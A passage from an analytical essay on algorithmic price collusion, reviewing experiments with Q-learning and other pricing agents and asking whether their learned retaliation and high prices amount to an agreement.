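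Even credible threats can support very different outcomes. Suppose the row agent defects in every second round while the column agent always cooperates, and both defect forever if either breaks the pattern. The row agent averages 4 a round and the column agent 1.5. At δ = 0.95, the column agent still does better by complying, because complying is worth at least 29.2 and breaking the pattern at most 24. The folk theorem does not determine which of the many equilibria patient agents will reach.

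Some economists therefore doubted that programs could collude by themselves. According to Klein, Kai-Uwe Kühn, Steven Tadelis and Ulrich Schwalbe argued that competitors would still have to settle on one outcome and the strategies to support it, which would realistically require illegal communication. Experiments can test whether programs can do this through trial and error alone.

### Forcing a price cut

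Calvano and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learning agents in a simulated market. Two firms sell competing versions of a product, and customers can buy either or neither. Each unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is about 1.47, and the monopoly price is about 1.92. As in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's later experiment, each agent could choose from 15 prices and had one period of memory, and the discount factor was 0.95.

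Each agent has 3,375 estimates to learn, one for each price in each situation. After each period, it updates only the estimate, Q, for the price it has just tried:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the new situation)

The learning rate α, which sets how much the latest experience counts, was 0.15 in the main experiment. The agents chose prices at random at first, then did so less and less often. Learning counted as complete when neither agent's preferred price in any of the 225 situations had changed for 100,000 periods. This took from about 400,000 to several million periods, depending on how much the agents experimented.

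High profits appeared mainly where threats of punishment could work. Over 1,000 sessions, the collusion index, computed from profits, averaged 0.85. With a discount factor of 0.35, it was only 0.16. Agents without memory earned only slightly more than the competitive profit, and the coarse price grid explained most of the difference.

The researchers then tested for threats directly. This is hardly possible with human managers, but Harrington points out that a program's strategy is written down. They froze both policies and forced one agent to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would maximize its immediate profit. Both agents then followed their policies again. The rival responded by cutting its own price, and in most cases prices returned to their old level after five to seven periods. When both agents had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival cut its price by about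 13%, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. The deviator's discounted profits were 3–4% lower than if it had not deviated. In more than 95% of cases across all sessions, the cut did not increase the deviator's discounted profits.

Two details suggest that the agents were doing more than drifting back to their usual prices after a disturbance. After a small cut, both agents went even lower before prices recovered. The deviator also kept its own price down when it regained control, although its rival's last price was still high. Calvano and colleagues are tempted to say that the deviator takes part in its own punishment, as Abreu's second rule requires. Later audits dispute whether responses like these are what keeps prices high.

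No pair of agents learned grim trigger. While agents are still experimenting, one of them will eventually cut its price, and under grim trigger both would then be stuck at low prices. The learned policies were much more forgiving, and in 92% of sessions they led back to the usual prices from every possible starting point.

In about half of Calvano and colleagues' sessions, each policy was a best response to the other in on-path situations, and agents that missed the best response usually lost very little. But the policies were very rarely best responses in all 225 situations. Sivachandran and Paleja model colluding Q-learning agents as implementing simple penal codes, which they acknowledge is an assumption. Taken literally, the assumption conflicts with Calvano and colleagues' results, because a simple penal code must be subgame perfect. An imperfect threat can still deter a rival that has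 learned from experience that price cuts are costly, since a Q-learning agent does not evaluate whether the retaliation makes sense.

### New partners

Calvano and colleagues also gave trained agents new partners, leaving learning on but stopping the random experiments. The collusion index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then rose quickly. The new pairs finished learning in less than a tenth of the time the original pairs had needed, but at a somewhat lower level of profit. When the researchers allowed random experiments again, the agents returned to the original level.

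This is close to the fairer test suggested earlier for Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's agents, whose policies stayed frozen when they changed partners. Calvano and colleagues' agents returned to high prices faster than they had first reached them. But the comparison favors the new pairs, because they made no random experiments, while the original pairs could not settle until theirs had nearly ended.

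The initial fall does not show that the original pairs had no agreement. Someone who has agreed to share a car with a neighbour has not agreed to share it with a stranger, but she can tell the two apart. The rematched agents had only the last two prices to go on, which do not identify the other seller, so they kept trying what had worked with their old partners.

### Other markets and other learners

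Klein had two Q-learning agents take turns setting prices, each seeing only the other's current price. With seven possible prices, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in an equilibrium with profits above the competitive benchmark, and 241 of these were at the price that maximizes joint profit. In those 241 runs, when Klein forced one agent to cut its price, a temporary price war followed, and that agent lost more from the war than it had gained from the cut.

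With 25 possible prices, the agents almost never reached an equilibrium. They usually undercut each other gradually until one jumped back to a high price, and then the decline began again. Within each run, the same agent always made the costly jump, and the other benefited from it. Average profits were still above the competitive benchmark, so someone looking only at profits could have mistaken these cycles for the collusive equilibria.

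Q-learning may be too slow to matter in real markets. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used soft actor-critic agents, whose neural networks update their estimates for many prices at once. This reduced the learning time from about a million periods to about 50,000, which is still nearly six years if prices change hourly. The agents also colluded less. Their collusion index averaged about 0.30, and only 36% of forced price cuts were unprofitable. In these cases, the rival punished the cut for one period, and the two agents then raised their prices step by step, matching each other. With only one period of memory, they cannot count how long a punishment has lasted, but they can tell from current prices how far the recovery has progressed. Most of the profitable cuts gained very little, typically hundredths of a percent.

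Frick's results also show a weakness in the test. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level, 41% of the price cuts were unprofitable, a larger share than at the end of training. Undercutting gains little near the competitive price even if nobody retaliates, so an unprofitable cut is evidence of punishment only if it would have been profitable had the rival not responded.

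Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, combine three tests for collusion in simulated markets with four electricity generators, each of which sees market prices but not the others' bids. In the first test, the researchers make one generator pursue immediate profit and check whether the others lower their bids and later raise them again. In the second, they retrain the agents with very little memory or concern for the future, which should make collusion harder. In the third, the generators take turns switching to whatever bid is most profitable at the time. If they had been colluding, the first to switch should gain initially but end up worse off as the others follow.

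Seredyński and Tsaousoglou applied the tests to the three most informative of their 18 simulated markets. Two passed all three tests. The third had high prices but failed every test. They attribute its prices to transmission limits, which give some generators market power whatever the others do.

In the two markets that passed the second test, the retrained agents stopped punishing, but their bids did not consistently fall, which was unexpected. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou count this as a pass because the punishment disappeared, though they accept that market power explains part of the high bids. But the result could also mean that the punishment had done little to keep bids high.

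*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) compared Q-learning agents with people in a game where simulated customers buy from the cheapest firm. The competitive price is 1 and the monopoly price is 4. With the learning settings Werner selected, pairs of agents charged 3.97 on average. Pairs of people, who could not communicate, averaged 2.14 in their first repeated game and 2.84 in their third. With three firms, experienced people did about as well as the agents. The people could at least think about one another's intentions, yet in pairs they colluded less than the agents did, so the degree of collusion is a poor guide to whether a pair has agreed on anything.

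The agents' policies made deviations unprofitable in 81.4% of the two-firm runs. The most common strategy that Werner could name was win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov. Pavlov narrowly fails to deter deviation in the prisoner's dilemma above, but it succeeds here. At a price of 4, each firm earns 120 a round. A firm that undercuts by charging 3 earns 180, a gain of 60. Both firms then charge 1 for a round and earn 30 each, so at δ = 0.95 the deviator loses 0.95 × 90 = 85.5, which is more than it gained.

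### Threats without consent

If a pair of agents passes every test, and undercutting would have been profitable had the rival not responded, then each agent has a reason to keep its price high, and that reason depends on what the other would do. This rules out the mistakes described earlier and meets part of what Hume required of an agreement.

But a threat can work without anyone's consent. An electric fence shocks every cow that touches it, and the cows soon keep to their field, but they have not agreed to the boundary. Similarly, the column agent in the lopsided equilibrium puts up with exploitation in every second round because the alternative is permanent defection. Gilbert allows that people can make agreements under threat, as Ben does when he agrees to marry Emily, but even Ben has to express his willingness, and the column agent can learn which actions earn the most reward without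 doing that.

Agents can also punish breaches of a rule that none of them chose. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022) describes simulated agents that forage for berries, some of which are poisonous with a delayed effect. The agents learn to avoid the poisonous berries better when eating them is taboo and other agents punish it. The designers built in the taboos, and the agents have an incentive to punish violations, as Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) explain in an earlier version of the work. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, raised the group's returns further, because a pointless rule can help agents learn to enforce and obey rules in general.

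These agents enforce a rule without having agreed to it. The pricing agents are a more interesting case, since nobody gave them a price to defend or rewarded them for retaliating. Still, their retaliation shows only that they learned to retaliate. People can also have an agreement without any punishment for breaking it. Two friends who trust each other may never have considered what they would do if one broke a promise.

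### Deterrence and complaint

A person who retaliates when someone breaks an agreement usually also has a complaint, because the other party said she would do something and didn't. Retaliation can deter without any such complaint, as long as it leaves the deviator worse off. We can try to tell whether an agent's retaliation involves a complaint by looking at which deviations it responds to.

In the pricing experiments, the researchers forced the price cut, so the deviating agent did not choose to deviate. A person with a complaint would normally drop it on learning this, but the rival sees only prices and cannot learn that the cut was forced. Calvano and colleagues raise a related problem for real markets. A seller may cut its price because its costs have fallen, and a rival that cannot see those costs must work out whether the cut is a deviation.

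The policy that Werner selected for the experiments with people responds to any mismatch in prices, regardless of who caused it or who gained from it. It charges 4 if both firms charged 4 in the last round or both charged 1, and otherwise it charges 1. Suppose both firms are charging 4 and the rival raises its price to 5. The agent sells to all sixty customers and earns 240 instead of 120, so it has no grounds for complaint, but it still drops its price to 1 in the next round. It would also charge 1 after cutting its own price by mistake, when only its rival would have grounds for complaint.

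Experimenters could look for complaints by varying the deviation, for example by forcing a price rise as well as a cut, or by letting the rival see that the deviator's costs had fallen. An agent that responded the same way every time would show no sign of a complaint. An agent that excused accidents would be harder to classify. Punishing a known accident is costly and discourages nobody, so an agent that punished only to deter would do well to excuse accidents too.

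A better test might be to add a third seller that charges a low price from the start. This hurts the other two as much as a deviation by either of them would, but the newcomer has not broken any understanding with them. If the original sellers retaliate only to protect their profits, they have the same reason to retaliate against the newcomer as against each other, whereas they could retaliate for a broken commitment only against each other.

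## Do learned policies really enforce anything?

When Calvano and colleagues forced a pricing agent to undercut its rival, the rival lowered its own price, both prices recovered within a few periods, and the undercutting was unprofitable. An enforced price would behave this way, but an unenforced one might too. To find out which it was, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran a longer series of tests on the frozen policies of 1,024 pairs of agents trained in the same simulated market. After a forced cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006. They nevertheless conclude that the agents have no punishment mechanism, meaning a rule that sustains a pattern by responding to departures in a way that makes them unprofitable. Some of their tests support this conclusion much better than others.

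### Price rises draw the same response

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one agent up to the monopoly price, the other cut its price in 960 pairs, from about 1.78 to about 1.51, and prices then recovered as they do after undercutting. Yet the rival had nothing to punish, because a seller that raises its price sends customers to its rival. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already reported price wars after price rises. They also found agents that settled on outcomes worse than the competitive one and penalized departures from them.

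An indiscriminate response can still deter undercutting. The Pavlov policy that Werner studied, for example, retaliates after any mismatch in prices, and undercutting it is unprofitable. Epivent and Lambin accept that such behaviour can occur in equilibrium. Their result makes it harder to believe that the rival is responding to a wrong, but it leaves open whether the response deters undercutting.

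### Why prices come back

When both policies are frozen, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair. There are only 225 pairs, so play must eventually return to an earlier one, and from then on it repeats the same cycle, which may be a single pair. Prices must therefore settle into some pattern after a disturbance, though not necessarily the one they followed before.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced what happens from all 225 starting points. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs (89%), every starting point led to the same pattern. Prices in these pairs will recover after any disturbance at all, so their recovery after a forced cut reveals nothing about how the agents treat undercutting in particular. To see how much of this came from learning, the researchers also filled 1,024 pairs of tables at random:

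| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Different final patterns per pair | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Forced deviations followed by a return to the old prices | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average periods until the return | 5.1 | 14.1 |

Learning makes prices return faster and more reliably after a forced cut, but even random lookup tables usually bring them back. With random tables, the route back is also indirect, which weakens an argument from the original experiment. After a small forced cut, the agents in that experiment lowered prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues thought that a system drifting back to rest would not do this, but a lookup table easily can, because neighbouring entries need not contain similar prices.

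However, agents that punish and then forgive would also return to their usual prices from every starting point. This test weakens one piece of evidence for punishment, but it is not evidence that punishment is absent.

### A partner ready to enforce the high price

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso next replaced each agent's partner with a hand-written grim trigger and started both sides at a cooperative price. Within four periods, 1,577 of the 2,048 agents (77%) undercut the partner and lost its cooperation for good. The agents' collusion index averaged 0.155 against nine scripted opponents and reached only 0.22 against an opponent that always charged the monopoly price.

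The agents clearly do not keep prices high with every player willing to do the same. This is weaker evidence of whether they would enforce a price against their own partners. An agent that sees only the last two prices cannot recognize a grim trigger before setting it off. And if the starting prices differed from those the agent had settled on in training, the agent was already in an off-path situation, where agents often respond with a low price.

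Another test compared how each agent responds to its rival's last price with the price that would maximize immediate profit. The two were only weakly related, with an average rank correlation of 0.18. But a policy that punishes need not maximize immediate profit, so this too is weak evidence against punishment.

The agents could have learned a punishment rule, because their tables were large enough to hold one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two such rules by hand in the same format, and both worked as intended. One charges the competitive price for as long as the rival's last price is too low, then forgives. The other punishes permanently, using its own last low price as a record that punishment has begun.

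### A single cut and a longer plan

The strongest evidence comes from calculating what a deviator could earn. The one-period cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs (92%). On average, the deviator gained 0.035 immediately and lost 0.208 afterwards. But in this test the deviator went straight back to its old policy, whereas a seller exploiting its rival would also plan what to do during the retaliation.

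Since the partner's policy is frozen, its response to every price is known, and the most profitable plan can be calculated exactly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that this plan would raise an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average, and by 93.7% in one case. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response. Both agents were doing so in just one of the 1,024 pairs, so only that pair was in equilibrium.

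In the prisoner's dilemma, a single defection can lower an agent's return even when repeated defection would raise it. Suppose each agent defects only in the round after it cooperated and the other defected. At δ = 0.95, mutual cooperation is worth 60. An agent that defects once and then follows its policy earns 51.3, because the two agents then take turns defecting. But an agent that defects in every round earns 61.0, because its partner cooperates again after each round of mutual defection, so its payoffs alternate between 5 and 1. An experimenter who forced only single defections would wrongly conclude that defecting does not raise an agent's return.

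Checking single deviations is enough only if the check covers every situation, including those during the punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think Calvano and colleagues found equilibrium in about half of their sessions because the earlier check covered only single deviations from on-path situations. Training also matters. In five pairs trained until their policies stopped changing, as in the original experiment, the best plan gained 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to tell how often such agents reach an equilibrium.

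*Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives a simpler example of apparent punishment. In its version of the market, sellers A and B can each charge only a high or a low price, and both charge the low price only after a round in which A undercut B. If an experimenter forces A to undercut B, both charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one, and A ends up worse off. This looks like punishment, but A never responds when B undercuts it, so B could keep undercutting forever. The prices that follow A's cut don't reveal this, but repeating the experiment on B would.

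The same work contains some of the best evidence that learned policies can enforce a price. With two prices there are only four situations, so den Boer and colleagues could identify every equilibrium. Of 1,000 trained pairs, 41% learned Pavlov and 2.4% learned grim trigger. Pavlov deters undercutting because undercutting gains 0.03 and the retaliation costs about 0.11. Another 3.6% always charged the low price, and the remaining 53% were not in equilibrium. Both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, so a substantial share of the high prices came from pairs without effective enforcement. Enforcement is probably easier to learn with four situations than with 225, because the agents try each one more often.

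### Deviations that nobody tried

The agents with 15 prices could have earned more, but they may have experimented too little to learn how. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, points out that late in training an agent experiments so rarely that it tests almost only single deviations. Suppose it experiments in 1% of periods, choosing at random from 15 prices. It will try a particular unusual price about once every 1,500 periods, but a particular sequence of two only about once every 2.25 million, which is longer than the 2 million periods of training in the 2026 audit.

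When a seller cuts its price once, its rival responds with a low price, so the cut looks like a mistake and the seller doesn't try the plan that would be profitable. The rival's response may therefore keep prices high during learning, even though it would not stop a seller that could plan ahead. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call the high prices "merely undisturbed", but they allow that retaliation may help against naive deviations. This concession matters because naive deviations are the only kind these agents are likely to make once they have settled.

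Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the pairs have reached a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is a best response to what it expects the other to do, and those expectations need only be correct about what happens in normal play. For example, two agents might always cooperate while each expects the other to follow grim trigger. Each cooperates because it expects to earn 60 by cooperating and 24 by defecting. In fact, either could earn 100 by defecting in every round, because the other would keep cooperating, but neither finds this out because neither ever defects.

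A Q-learning agent has estimates of payoffs rather than expectations about its rival. The researchers offer this account as an interpretation, not a proof. If it is right, it complicates the comparison with Hume. He thought each party to an agreement holds back because he supposes the other will too, whereas pricing agents might hold back because of mistaken estimates that neither has had occasion to correct.

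Courthoud used the missed opportunities to test for collusion. After training a pair, he froze one agent and let the other start learning again with plenty of experiments. The retrained agent found a more profitable policy if the pair had been keeping prices high, but not if its partner always charged the competitive price. This works only because learned collusion is imperfect. In a true collusive equilibrium, retraining would not increase the agent's profit, so the test would classify the best-enforced high prices as competitive.

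### Frozen agents with new partners

An agent that had learned a general way of keeping prices high should be able to use it with a new partner. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, tested this in a version of the market with 20 prices. In training, the collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the sellers' costs. When they froze the agents and paired them with others from separate, otherwise identical training runs, average profits fell to the competitive level. Letting the new pairs play for longer did not raise profits.

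Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting, meaning that the policies are too closely fitted to the training partner to work with any other. Two pairs could settle on the same high price with very different off-path policies. In one such pair, every starting point led back to the high price, while in another, some led elsewhere. When the researchers matched an agent from one pair with an agent from the other, the new pair never reached that price.

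Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed this on a larger scale, finding that the index fell from 0.669 to 0.134 across 2,000 random matchings. It fell to 0.138 even when the new partners had charged the same price in their original pairs, so different target prices don't explain the fall. Werner also found that results varied greatly when learned policies faced people, because people used different strategies against them.

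High prices can persist after a change of partner if the agents see less of each other's behavior. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let each agent see only its own last price, the index was almost the same with a new partner as with the old one, although these agents learned high prices in only some of the markets. When Courthoud forced an agent with the same restriction to cut its price, it lowered the price even further before raising it again, in effect punishing itself, while its rival did not react. Two such agents could keep prices high indefinitely without either responding to the other, so we should not treat high prices that persist with a new partner as a sign of agreement.

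Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that collusion here is "a convention a pair *keeps*" rather than a strategy that an agent has. That fits the rematching results, but these pairs do not have conventions in Lewis's sense. Driving on the right is a convention partly because no driver would gain by switching sides alone. In all but one of the pairs, at least one agent would gain by changing its policy alone. The patterns are arbitrary, as Burge emphasized conventions are, since agents that trained separately ended up with different ones.

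### Punishment in the shape of a graph

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (August 2026), by Nicolas Eschenbaum and Janusz Meylahn, presents evidence that seems to support the opposite conclusion. A strategy graph has a dot for every situation and an arrow from each situation to the next. Eschenbaum and Meylahn look for signs of punishment in the shape of this graph, without using any information about prices or profits.

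Their simplest example has two sellers and three prices, low, middle and high, which makes nine situations. In a competitive equilibrium, both charge the low price whatever happened last, so all nine arrows lead to "both low". In one of the collusive equilibria, both normally charge the middle price. If both charged the low price last time, they return to the middle one. After any of the other seven combinations, both charge the low price. Every deviation thus leads through "both low" before the usual prices resume. The researchers use five measures, which come out as follows for these two graphs:

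| Measure | Competitive | Collusive |
|---|---|---|
| Attractor in-degree: arrows leading straight into the final pattern | 9 | 2 |
| Maximum betweenness: situations whose route passes through the busiest stop on the way | 1 | 8 |
| Average path length: steps to the final pattern | 0.89 | 1.67 |
| Basin fraction: share of situations that lead to the main pattern | 1 | 1 |
| Number of final patterns | 1 | 1 |

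(The first measure counts the arrow from the final pattern to itself, and the second counts the busiest stop itself.)

The collusive example is a true equilibrium in which punishment deters deviation. Yet prices return to the same levels from every situation, and the sellers respond to a price rise exactly as they do to a cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found both features, among others, in their agents. Since the example combines these features with enforcement, neither can rule enforcement out.

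Eschenbaum and Meylahn then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning agents with 15 prices, varying how heavily the agents weighted future rewards. Pairs with a higher collusion index tended to have a situation that more of the routes back passed through (a correlation of 0.67), fewer arrows leading straight into the final pattern (−0.67) and longer routes (0.57). The other two measures were only weakly related to the index. Among the most collusive of the patient pairs, a single situation typically lay on the way back from almost all the others.

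Deviating could still be profitable despite these findings, because a graph without payoffs cannot show whether the deviator loses enough on the way back to cooperation to outweigh the gain. When one of two Pavlov agents deviates, for example, they go through mutual defection before cooperating again. The resulting loss is too small to deter deviation with the payoffs used so far, but large enough with den Boer and colleagues' payoffs, although the graph is identical.

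The bottlenecks might even be left over from the agents' starting estimates and have nothing to do with punishment. These estimates are the same in every situation and are based on what each price would earn against a rival that chooses at random. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that the best price against such a rival is about 1.58 in this market. If learning has barely changed an agent's estimates for a situation, the agent may still favour a price near 1.58 there, and many off-path situations could then lead to the same low pair of prices. Starting the agents with different random estimates in each situation could test this. Eschenbaum and Meylahn warn that a bottleneck may reflect arbitrary responses in rarely visited situations. They intend their measures to help decide which policies deserve a closer look, and say the measures cannot identify an agreement.

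The graphs make it less plausible that the off-path parts of the policies are just noise. But the bottlenecks partly remain even when the high prices disappear. In rematched pairs, whose average index was only 0.14, the busiest stop lay on the routes of an average of 89 out of a possible 224 situations.

### Lookup tables in one kind of market

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Q-learning agents with small lookup tables in versions of a single simulated market. The results depend on details of the set-up. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of prices from 15 to 200 without training the agents longer, the collusion index fell from 0.64 to 0.23. They think this happened because the agents had to spread the same number of experiments over many more situations.

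Neural-network agents can generalize from situations they have met to similar new ones, so they might learn threats that hold up better off-path. If they also choose at random or remember more of the past, their play need not settle into a short cycle. Researchers can still force price rises on these agents, change their partners and search for profitable deviations. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso leave open whether such agents learn to respond to deviations in a more discriminating way.

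### Does it matter that only one pair keeps the pattern?

The collapse of high prices after rematching is not in itself evidence against an agreement, since agreements between people also bind only the parties. But the high prices depend on a particular pair of policies, whichever sellers use them, while an agreement depends on who made it. Suppose you have agreed to share a car with a neighbour. If his habits change and he stops turning up, the agreement still exists and he has broken it. If a stranger has exactly his old habits, you still have no agreement with the stranger. With frozen pricing agents, any seller that used an exact copy of the partner's table would keep prices high, but the original partner would not if retraining had changed its table.

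Researchers could look for something closer to an agreement by giving agents a label that identifies each seller. They could then give the same new policy to an agent's old partner and to a stranger, and compare how the agent responds to each. If it tried to bring only the old partner back to the earlier price, for example, its behaviour would depend on who the partner was as well as on what the partner did.

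The profitable deviations do not rule out an agreement either, since people often keep agreements they would profit from breaking. Someone who knows she could gain 17.5% by breaking an agreement, and chooses not to, is keeping it. The pricing agents pass up the same gain because they have not discovered it, and when Courthoud let an agent learn again, it took the gain.

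## Can agents end up cooperating with no agreement at all?

Two agents can cooperate, or two sellers can keep their prices high, without having reached an agreement. They may be making the same mistake, or one may be steering or copying the other. A criterion for agreement has to exclude these cases.

### Cooperation without memory

An agent with no memory of earlier rounds cannot retaliate. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) found in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* that pairs of such agents can still cooperate most of the time, because of a mechanism they call *spontaneous coupling*.

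In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each agent has $2 and either keeps it or invests it in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the agents split it equally. At g = 1.8, the payoffs are:

| | Other invests | Other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Invest** | 3.60, 3.60 | 1.80, 3.80 |
| **Keep** | 3.80, 1.80 | 2.00, 2.00 |

Keeping the money always earns 20 cents more than investing it, whatever the other agent does. Both agents use Q-learning with just two estimates, one for investing and one for keeping. Each chooses at random in one round out of ten and updates only the estimate for the action it took. Play then goes through a cycle:

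1. While both agents invest, their estimates for investing reflect the high payoff from doing so together. Occasionally one keeps its money as an experiment, earns 3.80, and raises its estimate for keeping.
2. Eventually, one agent's estimate for keeping overtakes its estimate for investing, so it starts to keep its money. The other now earns only 1.80 by investing, and soon switches too.
3. Both now earn 2.00, and their estimates for keeping fall quickly. They rarely try investing, so their estimates for it barely change and still reflect the time when both invested.
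4. Investing soon has the higher estimate again for both agents, and they return to it at about the same time. Neither has spent long enough investing alone to learn how badly that pays.

Banchio and Mantegazza show that this kind of cooperation can last only if the agents choose at random in less than a fraction 1 − √((2 − g)/g) of rounds. At g = 1.8 the limit is two-thirds, and researchers usually set the rate at 10% or less. At 10%, their formula implies that about 99% of the time the agents prefer to invest. The proof assumes that both agents start with the same estimates, but similar cycles appear in simulations without this assumption. When g is low, the simulated agents learn to keep their money.

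The cycle looks like retaliation followed by forgiveness. If one agent kept its money permanently, the other would learn to do the same, so an experimenter who left learning on might conclude that each invests only if the other does. But the second agent would also learn to stop investing if it became less profitable for any other reason. If the experimenter turned learning off while both agents were investing, each would keep investing whatever the other did.

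Banchio and Mantegazza consider coupling a form of collusion because its results look just like those of a market in which sellers punish but cannot perfectly monitor one another. This resemblance is a good reason to worry about the prices, but it doesn't mean the agents have agreed on anything.

### What the other prices would have earned

Coupling disappears if the agents update all their estimates equally fast. An agent that kept its money while its partner did the same could work out that investing would have earned 1.80. Its estimate for investing would then fall too, and investing would not look better again.

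Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found that the same change has a large effect on prices. In their simulations, two sellers with a cost of 2 per unit compete for customers who buy from the cheaper seller and will pay up to 10. The agents have no memory and consider only current profit, so competition should bring prices down almost to 2. The results depended on what the agents learned from each sale:

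| What each agent updates | Final prices in 100 simulations |
|---|---|
| Only the price it charged | Median 8.34, lowest 5.06 |
| Every price, using what it would have earned | 2.13 in every simulation |
| The price it charged, and others where its estimates conflict with the rule that higher prices never sell more | 2.03 to 3.84 |

Agents of the first kind get stuck because their estimates for other prices are out of date. In one simulation, both sellers settled on 8.89 and earned about 3.45 each per period. Either could have earned almost twice as much by charging 8.79 and taking every customer. But each seller's estimate for 8.79 was no higher than its estimate for 8.89, so neither had a reason to try the lower price again.

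*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) found that prices showed little tendency to settle above the competitive level when five sellers competed instead of two. It also gave agents a memory and made them value future profits, so they could learn to punish price cuts. For these agents, learning from every price lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Asker and colleagues compared them with agents that could not respond to past prices and concluded that much of the price increase had nothing to do with punishment. So even when agents can punish price cuts, some of their restraint may come from out-of-date estimates.

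### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call high prices *genuine* collusion if sellers don't undercut because their rivals would retaliate, and *spurious* collusion if sellers are missing a chance to earn more. They argue that spurious collusion depends on how agents explore. Asker and colleagues' agents moved on to new prices mainly because their starting estimates were all too high, so each price they tried did worse than expected. In contrast, the agents in Calvano and colleagues' 2020 experiment explored at random.

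The 2023 study compared the two methods in a market where the cost was 1 and the monopoly price was 2. Agents without memory that explored at random almost always settled on about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while those that started with high estimates charged much more. With a memory of one period, agents with high starting estimates still charged high prices even if they put almost no weight on the future, when the threat of later punishment could not have deterred them from cutting prices. Agents that explored at random charged high prices only if they were patient. These patient agents retaliated when a price cut was forced, but agents with high starting estimates that lacked memory or patience did not.

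Random exploration does not always prevent spurious collusion. Banchio and Mantegazza's agents explored at random, though in only 10% of rounds, and Asker and colleagues found that adding random experiments to their own agents had only limited success in lowering prices. The label "genuine" also relies on the forced-price-cut test, which later audits of punishment have shown to be unreliable. The distinction between genuine and spurious collusion is still useful, because a seller that would undercut if it knew how much it could gain is not keeping an agreement.

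### Updating at different times

In most of this research, the two agents either set prices at the same time or take turns. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, let each agent update at random times and varied the probability that the other would update at the same moment. (Asker and colleagues use "asynchronous" differently, for agents that update one estimate at a time.) Agents without memory hardly colluded when they rarely updated together.

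Coupled agents have to return to high prices together. If one raises its price while the other is still charging a low one, it loses customers and learns that high prices don't pay. Conjeaud and colleagues showed this with two agents that could each choose only a high or a low price. The agents updated together 100,000 times and moved in and out of cooperation. When the agents were then made to update independently, their estimates sank and they ended up defecting most of the time.

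Among agents with memory, those that saw the rival's current price kept prices high and retaliated against price cuts even if they never updated together. Those that saw only the rival's average price since their own last update did so only if they often updated together. Staggering the updates is therefore a useful but inconclusive test for coupling, since it can also disrupt agents that respond to each other and need timely information to do so.

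### High prices without threats

Coupled agents are both making a mistake, but *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that high prices can also arise when neither seller would gain by changing its algorithm and neither makes a threat. One seller, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm, which eventually does about as well as the best fixed price. The other draws its price from the same distribution in every round and ignores what the learner does.

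Suppose two sellers have no costs, and customers buy from the cheaper one at any price up to 1. One seller is a learner, and the other picks its price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 each round. If the learner charges p, it is cheaper with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 1/2, so the learner settles there and earns 1/4 per round. The other seller makes a sale only when its price is below 1/2, and earns 1/8 per round on average. Customers therefore pay 3/8 on average, although competition would have brought the price close to 0.

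The second seller can do better with a different distribution. Suppose its price exceeds p with probability 0.37/p, for every p between 0.37 and the top of the range. The learner then earns 0.37 on average at any of these prices, and a tiny adjustment to the distribution makes a price near 1 the most profitable for the learner. The second seller undercuts the learner in about 63% of rounds, at an average price of 0.58, and the learner makes the sale in the rest. Each earns about 0.37, and customers pay 0.74 on average, which matches what Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated for the best fixed distribution.

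The second seller cannot be threatening the learner, because its prices never respond to what the learner does. The learner has no plan to punish anyone either. If both sellers instead use common types of no-regret algorithm, prices fall to the competitive level. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include high prices that arise without threats.

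Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, objects that collusion requires both parties to be complicit, and that only the second seller is behaving uncompetitively. In any single round, it would earn most by charging slightly less than the learner. It does not do this every time, because a learner that kept losing sales would lower its price. The learner is just doing what any good pricing algorithm would do when it faces steady demand. (Usage varies on this point. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) applies "algorithmic collusion" to any price above the competitive level, while recognizing the narrower sense in which several firms sustain the price jointly.)

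Hartline seems right that this is not an agreement. The second seller's restraint makes sense only because of how the learner would react. But the learner would charge the same price if customers' habits, rather than a rival's pricing, had produced the same pattern of sales. Hume required each party to hold back because the other will too, and here only the second seller does so.

### Cheating that spreads by example

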